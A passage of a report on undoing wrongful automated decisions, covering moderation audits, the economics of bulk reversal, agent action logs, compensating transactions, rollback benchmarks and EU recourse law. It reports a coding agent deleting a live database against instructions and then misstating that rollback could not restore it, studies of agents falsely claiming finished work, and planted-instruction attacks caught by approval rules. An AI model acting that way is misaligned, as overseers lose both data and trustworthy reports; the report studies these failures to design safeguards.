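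The problem seems to have lasted. In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Board of Veterans' Appeals (BVA) was checking a random sample of draft decisions each month but had not fully assessed why common errors occurred.

This result is a reason for caution about random audits, including the ones suggested earlier in this report. A random sample can give an unbiased estimate of the error rate only if its reviewers are free to find errors. If Meta judged its labellers or their managers by the precision figure it publishes, they would have a similar reason to let doubtful removals pass. There is no evidence that Meta does this. A published audit alone also doesn't show that anyone has corrected the mistakes it found.

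The reports the DSA requires have a related weakness. A manager who spends a month finding the cause of 10,000 wrong removals may lengthen the reported median time for handling complaints, and gets no credit in the report for correcting the identical cases.

### Fear of lawsuits

If one person wins an appeal, an organisation can describe the mistake as isolated. Admitting that it made the same mistake in 10,000 cases could help 10,000 people sue. This risk should matter most where the organisation has taken money. The Australian government, for example, faced a class action over Robodebt. Meta restores accounts one by one while denying a wider problem, perhaps for the same reason, although it may believe that there is no wider problem.

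The explanation is weaker for removed posts. Douek, quoted by Klonick, writes that in the United States users have "not even a colorable First Amendment claim" against platforms that restrict their speech. Other laws may apply, but an American user who loses a holiday photo is unlikely to win much in court.

If lawsuits were an organisation's main worry, it might also restore the other posts and lift the strikes without announcing it, and outsiders would rarely notice. Meta's figures are consistent with it having restored several hundred thousand posts in the EU without a complaint in early 2025. Fear of liability may therefore better explain why companies say so little about general errors than why they leave them uncorrected.

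### Abuse of appeals and misleading overturn data

Organisations also have good reasons to be careful with appeals. Some people appeal decisions they know to be right, and reviewing these appeals takes time away from people with real grievances. Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to stop processing complaints, for a time, from people who frequently make manifestly unfounded ones.

YouTube reported 1,516,915 suspensions of this kind in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard's compilation of the platforms' filings. All the other large services together reported about 137,000, even though TikTok alone decided more than twice as many complaints as YouTube. The difference is probably due more to how YouTube handles or counts complaints than to how often people abuse them.

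The number of suspensions is also surprisingly high compared with YouTube's other figures. YouTube refused about 6.3 million complaints in those six months. If each suspension followed three unfounded complaints, those complaints would make up 4.6 million of the refusals, or 72%. If each followed five, the total would be 7.6 million, more than YouTube refused. YouTube may suspend people after very few complaints, count repeated suspensions of the same person, or include complaints that aren't in the 6.3 million. Some of the abuse is surely real, but 1.5 million suspensions don't show that 1.5 million people abused the system. People YouTube suspends by mistake also lose one way to contest its later errors.

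Abuse becomes more tempting if appeals trigger corrections automatically. Schwartz's (1995) *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* raised a similar problem with Shavell's model. If only people with good cases appealed, a rational judge would treat the appeal itself as evidence of an error. But if judges granted appeals for that reason, people with bad cases would appeal too, and an appeal would no longer be evidence of an error.

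Shavell's answer was that judges should decide on what happened at the trial and ignore what the decision to appeal suggests. This is good advice for platforms too. If Meta restored every copy of a video after five people appealed, supporters of a terrorist group could easily get its videos restored by arranging five appeals. They would gain very little if the appeals only prompted a reviewer to watch the video.

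The Oversight Board recommended that Meta use trends in overturn rates to decide how quickly and how severely to act on posts awaiting a cross-check review. Meta objected that enforcement "should not be solely based on historical overturn data", because the data would omit decisions made under policy exceptions, such as exceptions that only specialist teams can apply.

This is a fair point, but the Board had asked Meta only to let the trends inform its decisions, not to rely on them alone. Meta has built an internal dashboard that includes overturn rates as one trend among many, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Overturn data help in choosing where to look but are a poor basis for deciding what to reverse.

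### When to reverse decisions in bulk

Once an organisation has found a group of decisions with a shared cause, it can leave them alone, reverse them all, or review each one. Let *p* be the share that are wrong, *h* the harm of leaving a wrong decision in place, and *m* the harm of undoing a right one. Reversing everything prevents an average harm of *p* × *h* per decision and causes an average harm of (1 − *p*) × *m*. It is therefore better than doing nothing when:

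p / (1 − p) > m / h

If restoring a bad post does as much harm as leaving a good one down, bulk reversal is better once more than half of the decisions are wrong. That threshold rises to about 91% if restoring a bad post does ten times as much harm, and falls to about 9% if it does a tenth as much.

Michigan's fraud findings show how the rule works. On review, the state reversed 85% of the findings that software had made alone, so there were 5.7 wrong findings for every right one. Cancelling them all at once would have been better than leaving them in place unless clearing a real fraudster did more than 5.7 times as much harm as leaving an innocent person accused. Of the findings that also involved an investigator, 44% were wrong, which lowers that harm ratio to about 0.8 and makes the case for bulk reversal much weaker.

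By contrast, Meta's audits suggest that about 9% of Facebook's removals are mistakes. Restoring everything Facebook has removed would do more good than harm only if restoring a scam or threat did less than a tenth of the harm of leaving a legitimate post down. The rule is useful for groups of removals with a known fault, such as those caused by one bad entry in a match bank.

Individual review is a third option. If checking a case costs *c* and the reviewer is always right, review is better than doing nothing when *p* is above *c*/*h*, and better than bulk reversal when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*m*. Suppose 10,000 removals share a cause, a wrong removal does $20 of harm, restoring a bad post does $5 of harm, and a check costs $2. Review is then best when between 10% and 60% of the removals are wrong.

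| Share of removals that are wrong | Net benefit of reversing all | Net benefit of reviewing all | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$37,500 | −$10,000 | Leave them |
| 30% | $25,000 | $40,000 | Review each one |
| 80% | $150,000 | $140,000 | Reverse all |

Shavell (2010), in *Design of the Appeals Process*, reaches a similar result for courts that can hold a short preliminary review before a full appeal. If the chance of reversal is high enough, the case should go straight to a full appeal, because the preliminary review would usually only add to the cost. Shavell leaves the choice to the person appealing, who knows how strong the case is. When nobody has appealed, the organisation has to estimate *p* itself.

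A small sample is often enough to decide whether to reverse a whole batch of removals. Suppose an engineer thinks that either 5% or 80% of 10,000 removals are wrong, with equal probability. Reviewing them all would bring an average benefit of $65,000, and reversing them all would bring $56,250. Checking 50 at random costs $100 and should reveal two or three mistakes if the rate is 5% and about 40 if it is 80%. The engineer can then be almost certain which rate is right. Leaving the removals alone at 5% and reversing them all at 80% brings an average benefit of $74,900 after paying for the sample.

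Sampling isn't worthwhile for a group of 30 posts, because someone can read them all. A very large sample is also unnecessary when *p* is close to a threshold. At 60% in this example, reviewing and reversing are equally good, so choosing the worse one near that point makes little difference.

Review is less useful if reviewers repeat the original mistake. If 30% of the removals are wrong but a confusing instruction leads reviewers to confirm half of those, the benefit of reviewing all 10,000 falls from $40,000 to $10,000, and reversing every removal without review becomes the better choice. An organisation should correct the instruction before it pays for new reviews.

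Undoing a correct decision can do far more than $5 of harm. If the posts are threats of violence, and restoring one does $200 of harm on average, individual review is best for any share of mistakes between 10% and 99%. But an organisation can reverse the parts of a penalty separately. Lifting a strike is usually much less dangerous than restoring a threat, so Meta could immediately lift all the strikes in a doubtful group and have people read the posts before restoring any.

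These calculations count harm to everyone, but a company that counts only its own costs may reach a different answer. Suppose it bears just $2 of the $20 harm from a wrong removal but all $5 of the harm from restoring a bad post, perhaps because of public criticism. Checking a removal costs $2 and saves the company at most $2, so it never gains by checking. Reversing every removal without checking benefits it only if more than 71% are wrong. If 30% are wrong, the company will leave all 10,000 removals in place, including 3,000 mistakes, even though reviewing them would bring the company and its users a combined net benefit of $40,000.

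## What an AI agent must record so that its actions can be reversed

To reverse a wrong decision, an organisation has to know everything the decision changed. This is harder when the decision came from an AI agent, which can use software tools to close an account, withhold money and write to other companies within a minute. The agent can also fully admit its error without reversing any of these actions.

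### The deleted Replit database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had told it to change nothing without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent called this "a catastrophic failure on my part," according to Fortune (2025).

That was correct, but the agent also wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature couldn't restore the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his 19 July post that "the rollback did work", though Fortune reported that he recovered the data manually. The Stack quotes a description of the feature that lists "any database changes" among the things it restores. If Lemkin had trusted the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

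The agent also wrote that it had panicked, but a language model can produce an explanation like that whether or not it is true. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases probably helps most, because an agent that can reach only a test copy can't delete the live one.

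### Agents that report work they haven't done

Agents also report successes that never happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with what had happened in the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, using eight families of models. In 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, the agent claimed to have done something it had not, such as issuing a refund. This happened in about one in ten of all airline and retail tasks.

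In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, false claims made up only 3% of failures. This checking may not explain the whole gap, because the telecom tasks may have differed in other ways. Asking a second model to read the conversation was much less useful. None of the five AI judges scored above 0.65 at telling false claims from real successes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored poorly because they tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. Newer judges may do better.

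The problem also appears in real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports (37%). In one session, an agent reported that it had fixed an error about missing database tables. It had changed the code, but the new routine discarded every command it was supposed to run. The user found out only after restarting the server and seeing the same error. When a user objected and the agent conceded, as happened here, sorting out the problem took 4.3 more user messages on average.

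*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report.

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) concludes that an agent's status report is useful for diagnosis but unsafe to rely on alone when software can read the state directly. A wrongly closed account should therefore count as restored only after software has checked the account itself.

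### The record of one suspension

Suppose an online marketplace uses an agent to police its sellers. On Monday the agent finds that a photo in a lamp shop's listing matches one on a list of known counterfeits. It does four things:

1. It suspends the shop.
2. It withholds a payout of €1,800 due on Friday.
3. It reports the shop to a fraud-warning service that other marketplaces use.
4. It emails 25 recent buyers that their lamps may be fake.

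Counterfeiters had stolen the photo from the shop, and someone had put it on the list by mistake. The marketplace needs a record like this one to undo the damage.

| Part of the record | Entry for the lamp shop |
|---|---|
| Person affected | Seller 4471, with contact details and language |
| Evidence | Copies of the listing and photo as they were on Monday, and the matching list entry, number 882 |
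| Rule and versions | The counterfeit rule in force, and saved versions of the model, its instructions and the photo list |
| Earlier state | Shop open, 38 listings visible, 2 hidden by the seller, payout due on Friday |
| Actions | Four tool calls, each with its time, request number and the other system's reply |
| Authority | Permission to suspend shops and hold up to €5,000, and the team that granted it |
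| Later actions | Anything that people or software did because of the suspension |
| Undo steps | One for each action, with the inputs and permission it needs |

The copies matter because the seller may edit or delete the listing. Without them, a marketplace could end up like the platforms that can't find the post behind a ban. Recording each listing's earlier state prevents a smaller mistake, because an instruction to show all 40 listings would also publish the two the seller had hidden.

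The number 882 is the most useful entry for other shop owners, because the marketplace can use it to find every other shop that the agent suspended over the same photo, including those whose owners never complained. Meta had no such identifier linking the posts it removed while its guidance about Öcalan was missing.

Later actions that depend on a mistaken one are easy to overlook. Say that on Tuesday another agent suspends a shop owned by the lamp seller's sister, because both shops use the same bank account. If that agent records only "linked to a suspended seller", restoring the lamp shop will leave the sister's shop closed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. Someone who discovers a bad record can then find a limited set of effects to correct. Only 27 of the 435 works in the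 survey offered any way to roll back.

The software that carries out the tool calls should record the actions, since the model's own account may be wrong. The model can add its reasons in a separate field. The undo steps should come from people who have tested them, because an agent that works them out after a mistake could repeat the error in the Replit case.

### What can be undone exactly

Some actions can be undone exactly, some can only be offset by a second action, and some can't be undone at all. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever is undoing the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the change.

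| Action | Undo step | What may stay changed |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the shop | Reopen it and show the same 38 listings | Sales lost while it was closed |
| Withhold the payout | Release €1,800, plus compensation for any delay | Nothing if the money arrives by Friday |
| Report the shop | Withdraw the report | Decisions that other marketplaces have already made |
| Email the buyers | Send a correction | The buyers have read the accusation |

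An action can also become harder to undo over time. On Wednesday, the marketplace can fully reverse the hold because no payment is late yet. By the following Monday, it can only offset the delay, perhaps by paying interest. If the owner has missed the rent and lost the premises by then, releasing the money won't recover the premises.

Few of the tools that agents use seem to allow exact reversal. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools and judged that 333 change nothing, mostly because they only read information. Of the other 203, they rated 31 (15%) as exactly restorable, 18 (9%) as possible to offset at a known cost, 39 (19%) as hard to recover from, and 115 (57%) as irreversible.

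These ratings are drafts, and one of the two researchers later reviewed a sample of them with help from an AI. The sample included all 31 tools rated exactly restorable, but the reviewer put only two tools in that class. Although the review wasn't independent, it suggests that people easily overestimate how much they can undo.

### Compensating transactions

Database researchers worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. A long transaction, such as booking several flights for one customer, can lock records that other customers need. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting it into shorter transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, and releasing the records after each one. Each transaction gets a compensating transaction, C, that reverses its meaning. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

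T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

Either the whole job succeeds, or it stops after step *j* and the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order.

A compensating transaction reverses the job's own change while keeping changes that others have made since. Suppose a flight has 40 bookings and the job adds one, making 41. Another customer then books, making 42. The compensating transaction subtracts one, leaving 41, because writing back the old value of 40 would lose the other customer's booking.

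Waghmare and Sufi tested the same mistake with text files. In all eight tests where someone had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the agent's saved copy erased that person's work. A method that compared the versions kept the later edit if it was in a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged if both edits were on the same line. So if the lamp seller has lowered some prices since Monday, the marketplace should undo only the suspension and keep the new prices.

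To prepare for compensation, an agent needs to find the compensating operation for each tool it uses, as *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes, and save the inputs that operation will need. In the lamp shop's case, the warning service will probably require the number it gave the report on Monday, and an agent that didn't save the number may be unable to withdraw the report.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) adds that a compensation is a separate operation that needs its own permissions and can itself fail. The marketplace's agent might have permission to report sellers but not to withdraw reports.

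Garcia-Molina and Salem's system records each command before acting on it. If an AI agent didn't do this and crashed just after sending a report, nobody might know there was a report to withdraw. Their system also safely stores the compensating code, which undoes a command's effects, because it may need that code after a crash.

The marketplace needs a way to compensate for every step of a suspension, including the last. The original saga design has no compensating transaction for the last step, because the job is complete once that step succeeds. But a wrongful suspension usually comes to light after every step has succeeded.

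### Undoing the lamp shop's suspension

On Thursday, the marketplace accepts that the photo belongs to the shop. It could then proceed in this order:

1. Delete entry 882 from the photo list. Otherwise the agent may suspend the shop again as soon as it reopens, much as Meta banned some people again after restoring their accounts.
2. Email the 25 buyers to correct the accusation.
3. Withdraw the report from the fraud-warning service.
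4. Release the payout. The payment company checks the warning service, so it might have refused before step 3.
5. Reopen the shop with its 38 listings.
6. Reopen the sister's shop.
7. Check every result in the system concerned, and tell both sellers what has and hasn't changed.

Steps 2 to 5 undo Monday's actions in reverse order, except that the sister's shop, which closed last, shouldn't reopen first. If it reopened while the lamp shop was still suspended, the check for linked accounts would close it again.

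Suppose the connection fails during step 4, after the marketplace has asked the payment company to release €1,800 but before a reply arrives. The seller may get €3,600 if the marketplace asks again, or nothing if it gives up.

The safest solution is to send the same request number with every attempt, so the payment company can recognise a repeat and avoid paying twice. If the company doesn't support this, the marketplace should check whether the payment went through before trying again. If it can't find out, it should record the result as unknown and pass the case to a person. Garcia-Molina and Salem say manual repair is "definitely not an elegant solution, but it is a practical one". They also suggest trying an alternative version of the failed step.

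Reopening the shop (step 5) doesn't depend on the payout, so the shop shouldn't have to stay closed until the payout is resolved. The record should then describe the suspension as partly reversed, with the payout still unresolved, so that nobody closes the case just because most of the steps worked.

### Tests of recovery and rollback

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of failure on 12 workflows, including wire transfers and subscription renewals. Each trial ran twice, once with everything working and once with the connection failing after the outside system had made the change but before the agent received confirmation.

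Two small open models completed 84% of the normal runs. When the normal run had succeeded, they recovered from a lost confirmation only 47% of the time. Agents that simply retried caused a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, in 53% of trials.

Newer commercial models had the same problem. With simple retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in only about 21% of the trials they could otherwise complete. When the researchers made every receiving system recognise repeated requests, their recovery rate rose to 97%, with no duplicates. This suggests that the design of the tools matters more here than the agent's ability. None of the four models is among the strongest available in December 2026, but even an excellent agent can't know whether a payment went through if it has no way to check.

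Recovery was much harder when a change failed partway through. On four workflows with several parts, three of the four methods never recovered. The fourth method, which checked the outside system before retrying, recovered 26% of the time.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of fault, including failures during the undo itself, which Sah and colleagues didn't test. Its system, also called Atomix, lets an agent carry out reversible actions immediately but holds back irreversible ones until the whole job is ready to finish. If the job fails, the system compensates for the reversible actions in reverse order and discards the ones it held back. With a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call, it completed 17 of 30 retail tasks without leaving unwanted effects. Restoring a checkpoint, a saved state from earlier in the job, achieved this on 16 tasks, and the other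 six methods on at most two.

The difference was clearer for emails. In 500 trials, the agent tried to send an email as part of a job that then failed, so the email should not have gone out.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email mislabelled as reversible | 300 |

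Every method also sent all 500 emails it should have, so Atomix didn't avoid wrong emails by blocking everything. Two other methods sent no wrong emails either, but they needed more custom code for each tool. The last row shows how much the results depend on the labels, which is a concern because Waghmare and Sufi's reviewer often disagreed with the draft ratings.

In all of these tests, something visibly went wrong during the job. In the lamp shop's case, all four actions worked, but the decision behind them was wrong. Atomix would have released the email to the buyers unless the marketplace had added its own check of the evidence. These results are therefore more useful for dealing with crashes and lost connections than for correcting a wrongful decision discovered three days later.

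### Why a rollback doesn't recall an email or a payment

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, meaning the information it works from, from the state of the world. Software can always roll back the context, but only part of the state of the world. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both together if the changes happened in an environment the system controls. This can work well for files and test databases.

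Restoring the marketplace's database doesn't undo an email the agent has sent, because the buyer's copy is on another company's server. A completed payment is likewise in another bank's records, and the recipient may already have spent the money. Getting it back usually takes a second payment in the other direction, which somebody else has to agree to.

Even when a system successfully undoes an effect, a consequence outside the system may survive. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) calls this "phantom compensation." If another marketplace has already closed the lamp shop's account because of the warning, withdrawing the warning won't reopen the account. The marketplace that withdraws the warning should find out from the service who received the report, so that it can contact them too.

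A rollback can also make things worse. Suppose the marketplace restores its whole database from Sunday's backup. This erases the record of Monday's emails, but the emails are still in the buyers' inboxes. The agent may then find the same photo and email all 25 buyers again. Checkpoints failed similarly in the Atomix tests, where the repeated calls sent some emails that should never have gone out. The record of actions therefore has to be stored where a rollback can't erase it.

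Rolling back the agent itself also can't undo what it has already done to users. It can restore the agent's earlier behaviour, if the old instructions were saved. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) reports that a saved copy of an agent's old instructions brought back its earlier behaviour, but an undo written by a model that couldn't see those instructions did not. The test covered only three similar rewrites, but it is a good reason to save the instructions themselves and not just their version number.

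### Delay and approval before irreversible actions

If an action can't be undone, the best time to catch a mistake is before the agent acts. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds all outside effects until it has checked the job against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the relevant policy. The marketplace could also tell the seller immediately but wait 24 hours before warning buyers and other marketplaces.

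Suppose a marketplace suspends 10,000 shops a month for counterfeiting and 500 of the suspensions are wrong. If it waits a day before sending warnings, and sellers get 200 of the wrong suspensions corrected in that time, those 200 false accusations never leave the marketplace. If each would have caused €500 of harm, the delay prevents €100,000 in total. But it also makes 9,500 justified warnings a day late. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay costs buyers less than about €10.50 per justified warning. That may well be true for a fake designer lamp, but not for one that could catch fire. For dangerous goods, the marketplace could have a person check the evidence and send the warning straight away.

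Human approval takes more work. At three minutes per check, reviewing all 10,000 suspensions takes 500 hours a month. If the agent proposes warning other companies in only 1,000 cases, reviewing just those takes 50 hours. The savings depend on choosing the right actions for review.

Waghmare and Sufi estimated the burden by applying different approval rules to recorded agent runs. They also looked at 29 attacks in which planted instructions made the agent do something harmful.

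| Approval rule | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Attacks paused for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Only severe actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Any action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Their rule, which also tracks what the agent has read | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

Their rule covered all 29 attacks with only nine more requests than the second rule. However, it covered the 11 extra attacks only because it treated web pages the agent opened as a possible way for data to leak. The runs also came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More importantly, a pause helps only if the person looks carefully and refuses. Someone who gets more than one request per task may soon approve them all without reading.

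Acting right away is sometimes more cautious than waiting. If the lamp shop really were selling fakes, a payout on Friday could be very hard to recover, while holding the money for a few days would do little damage. A sensible compromise is a hold that ends on Friday unless a person has looked at the evidence and renewed it. The agent can then act quickly, but its decision won't stay in force just because nobody reviewed it.

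### Privacy and storage

Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If each suspension needs 5 megabytes for photos, text and logs, 10,000 suspensions a month take up 600 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Recording everything an agent reads could take far more space, but most of that isn't needed to undo its actions.

Privacy is a more serious problem, because the evidence may include buyers' addresses, private messages and identity documents. A record that wrongly identifies someone as a counterfeiter can also harm them if it leaks, or if another agent later counts it as a previous offence. After a reversal, the marketplace should mark the accusation as wrong and exclude it from future risk scores. The GDPR also bars organisations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it.

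The marketplace could store the list of actions, versions and undo steps separately from the photos and messages. The list is small and contains little personal information beyond the seller's identity. The photos and messages are more sensitive, so fewer people should have access to them, and the marketplace could delete them once the deadline for challenging the decision has passed and no case is open. Keeping only a digital fingerprint of each photo would save space and reveal less, but a fingerprint can only confirm that a copy supplied by the seller matches the original. It can't replace a photo that nobody has kept.

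Deleting the evidence makes a mistake harder to correct if it is discovered late. Suppose the marketplace deletes the photos after seven months and discovers the error in entry 882 in the eighth month. It can still find every shop the agent suspended because of that entry, but it can no longer review each case. It would have to decide whether to reverse all the suspensions based on how often the entry was wrong in the cases it can still check.

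## Building and testing a recourse process for AI agents

A good record makes it possible to undo an agent's mistake, but someone still has to find the mistake and act on it. A recourse process gives people a way to contest a decision and obtain a remedy. It should also help anyone affected by the same mistake who never contests it.

### The process step by step

The table sets out a possible process for the marketplace whose agent wrongly suspended the lamp shop. The deadlines are suggestions, and an agency that can cut off someone's rent money would need shorter ones.

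| Step | Who is responsible | Deadline | If they miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | The manager in charge of the agent | When the penalty starts | The software blocks the penalty |
| 2. Challenge | The head of appeals | Open for six months, with a receipt within a day | The time for review still runs from the day of the appeal |
| 3. Independent review | A reviewer who had no part in the decision | 7 days after the appeal | The marketplace lifts the penalty until the review is done, unless that would be dangerous |
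| 4. Reversal | The operations manager | 1 day after the review | The head of appeals takes over, and the seller gets a fixed payment for each extra day |
| 5. Search for similar cases | The manager of the faulty rule or list | 7 days after the review | A senior manager decides whether to lift all the linked penalties |
| 6. Notification of people who never appealed | The head of appeals | 7 days after the search | The software sends a standard notice |
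| 7. Change to the cause | The manager of the faulty rule or list | 30 days after the review | The agent may only propose this penalty |
| 8. Confirmation | An internal auditor | 60 days after the review | The case stays open and counts as uncorrected in published figures |

The notice should state that a photo matched entry 882 on the list of counterfeits, and show the seller that entry, because an honest seller can do little to contest a notice that reads only "your shop broke our counterfeit policy". The notice should also go out by email, because a suspended seller may be unable to log in. The appeal form should accept evidence such as the original photo file.

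The reviewer needs time, access to the evidence and permission to overrule the agent. The marketplace shouldn't judge reviewers by how often they uphold its decisions, or they will have a reason to overlook mistakes, as the attorneys at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals did.

Once the reviewer finds the mistake, the marketplace should stop using entry 882 immediately. The 30 days in step 7 are for finding out how the photo got on the list and preventing similar mistakes.

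Other sellers whom the agent suspended over the same photo shouldn't have to apply to get their shops back. The notice in step 6 should tell them what the marketplace has restored, which other companies it warned about them, and how to claim for further losses. The auditor in step 8 then checks a random sample of these cases in the shop, payment and warning systems.

### What EU law requires

Three EU laws cover parts of this process, in addition to the complaint rules in the DSA.

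Article 22 of the GDPR, as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The article sets no deadline for correcting a wrong decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article.

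Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human took part, but it only gives people a right to an explanation. According to the current text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies to decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to change the decision.

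Article 86 of the EU AI Act formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, the date given in agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, but it has no practical effect until 2 December 2027. The AI Omnibus, a July 2026 law amending the Act, kept the general start date (FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026, sets out the changes). However, the amended text on EUR-Lex postpones the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until December 2027. While the amendment was still a draft, the Commission explained that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply (Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII*, 2025).

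Even then, Article 86 will have gaps. The Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission's explanation also uses content moderation as an example of a use that isn't high-risk, so the article probably won't help most people whose posts a platform removes.

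Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive is much closer to a full recourse process. It covers people who work through platforms such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, including those without an employment contract. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the platform must:

- give written reasons for restricting, suspending or closing an account, or for refusing payment, by the day the decision takes effect;
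- send a precise, reasoned written reply within two weeks when a worker asks for a review;
- correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights without delay, and "within two weeks of the adoption of the decision" at the latest;
- offer adequate compensation for the damage if it can't correct the decision;
- take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in future, if appropriate by changing the automated system or no longer using it.

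Article 10 of the directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. An AI agent could therefore recommend suspending a courier but couldn't make the decision itself. The platform's human overseers must have the authority to override automated decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal for using it.

Read literally, the deadlines can require a platform to correct a decision before its reply to a request for review is due. Suppose a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to reply but, on this reading, only until 15 March to correct the decision. A court might instead decide that the correction period starts with the outcome of the review. To be safe, a platform would need to check suspensions before anyone complains.

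A platform might also argue that a decision was mistaken under its own rules but didn't infringe the worker's rights. The duty to prevent recurrence concerns future decisions and doesn't expressly require the platform to find other couriers it has already suspended for the same reason.

| Duty | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 86 | Platform Work Directive Article 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the decision | Elsewhere in the GDPR | Yes | Yes |
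| Review it on request | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions | No | Yes, with a reply within two weeks |
| Correct it by a fixed date | No | No | Yes, within two weeks |
| Compensate the person | Elsewhere in the GDPR | No | If correction is impossible |
| Prevent similar decisions | No | No | Yes |
| Find earlier decisions with the same mistake | No | No | No |

The lamp shop probably couldn't use Article 11. The directive applies to platforms that organise people's work, and Article 11 excludes workers who also count as business users under another EU law. The marketplace could still adopt the same deadlines voluntarily.

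### Where the Platform Work Directive stands

The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which EU countries had to have in force by 2 December 2026. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that 23 countries missed the deadline and four met it. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having implemented the directive. The fourth country appears to be Lithuania, judging by the subject tags on Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

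About half of the 24 countries without a law on 1 December were debating one, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that Germany had published no draft by late September and that its upper house had just asked the government for a bill. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged countries to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

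Until a country writes the directive into national law, workers there generally can't rely on it directly against a private company. A courier in Germany still has rights under the GDPR and national law, but these may not yet include the two-week deadline. The delay matters because about 43 million people in the EU work through apps.

### What to do when a review is late

If a penalty stays in force until someone reviews it, the seller loses income during every delay, and the marketplace may save money by employing too few reviewers. If the penalty lapses when a review is late, the marketplace has a reason to review appeals on time, but some dishonest sellers will get their shops back.

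The better choice depends on how many of the overdue appeals are justified. Suppose 100 appeals are overdue and 30 come from honest sellers who each lose €100 a day. Lifting all 100 penalties saves those sellers €3,000 a day. If each of the other 70 sellers does €30 of harm to buyers per day, lifting the penalties costs buyers €2,100 a day, so lifting them is better on balance. Above about €43 of daily harm per dishonest seller, leaving the penalties in place is better. The trade-off is the same as for bulk reversal, except that lifting a penalty is temporary.

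A counterfeiting ring could also abuse automatic lapsing by filing thousands of appeals to overwhelm the reviewers and get its shops reopened. The marketplace could reduce this risk by letting only a seller's first appeal trigger a lapse, and by excluding sellers with strong evidence against them. But the agent's confidence alone shouldn't count as strong evidence, because the agent may have been confident about the lamp shop too.

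Lifting only part of the penalty is often a good compromise. After seven days, the marketplace could reopen the lamp shop but keep the disputed listing hidden and hold the money from new sales. This would let an honest seller resume trading and prevent a counterfeiter from immediately disappearing with the proceeds.

For goods that might injure someone, a named manager could keep the full penalty in place for three more days by recording the specific danger. The manager would have to do this again every three days so that the exception doesn't become permanent through neglect. Meta's match banks already have a similar default, which suspends enforcement against an item when its review is late.

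### Whether a second AI model can review the first

AI review is attractive because a second model could give the lamp shop an answer within minutes. It works well if that model catches the first one's mistakes, but models often make the same mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. That sounds low, but it means that the ten judges gave only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives the same result:

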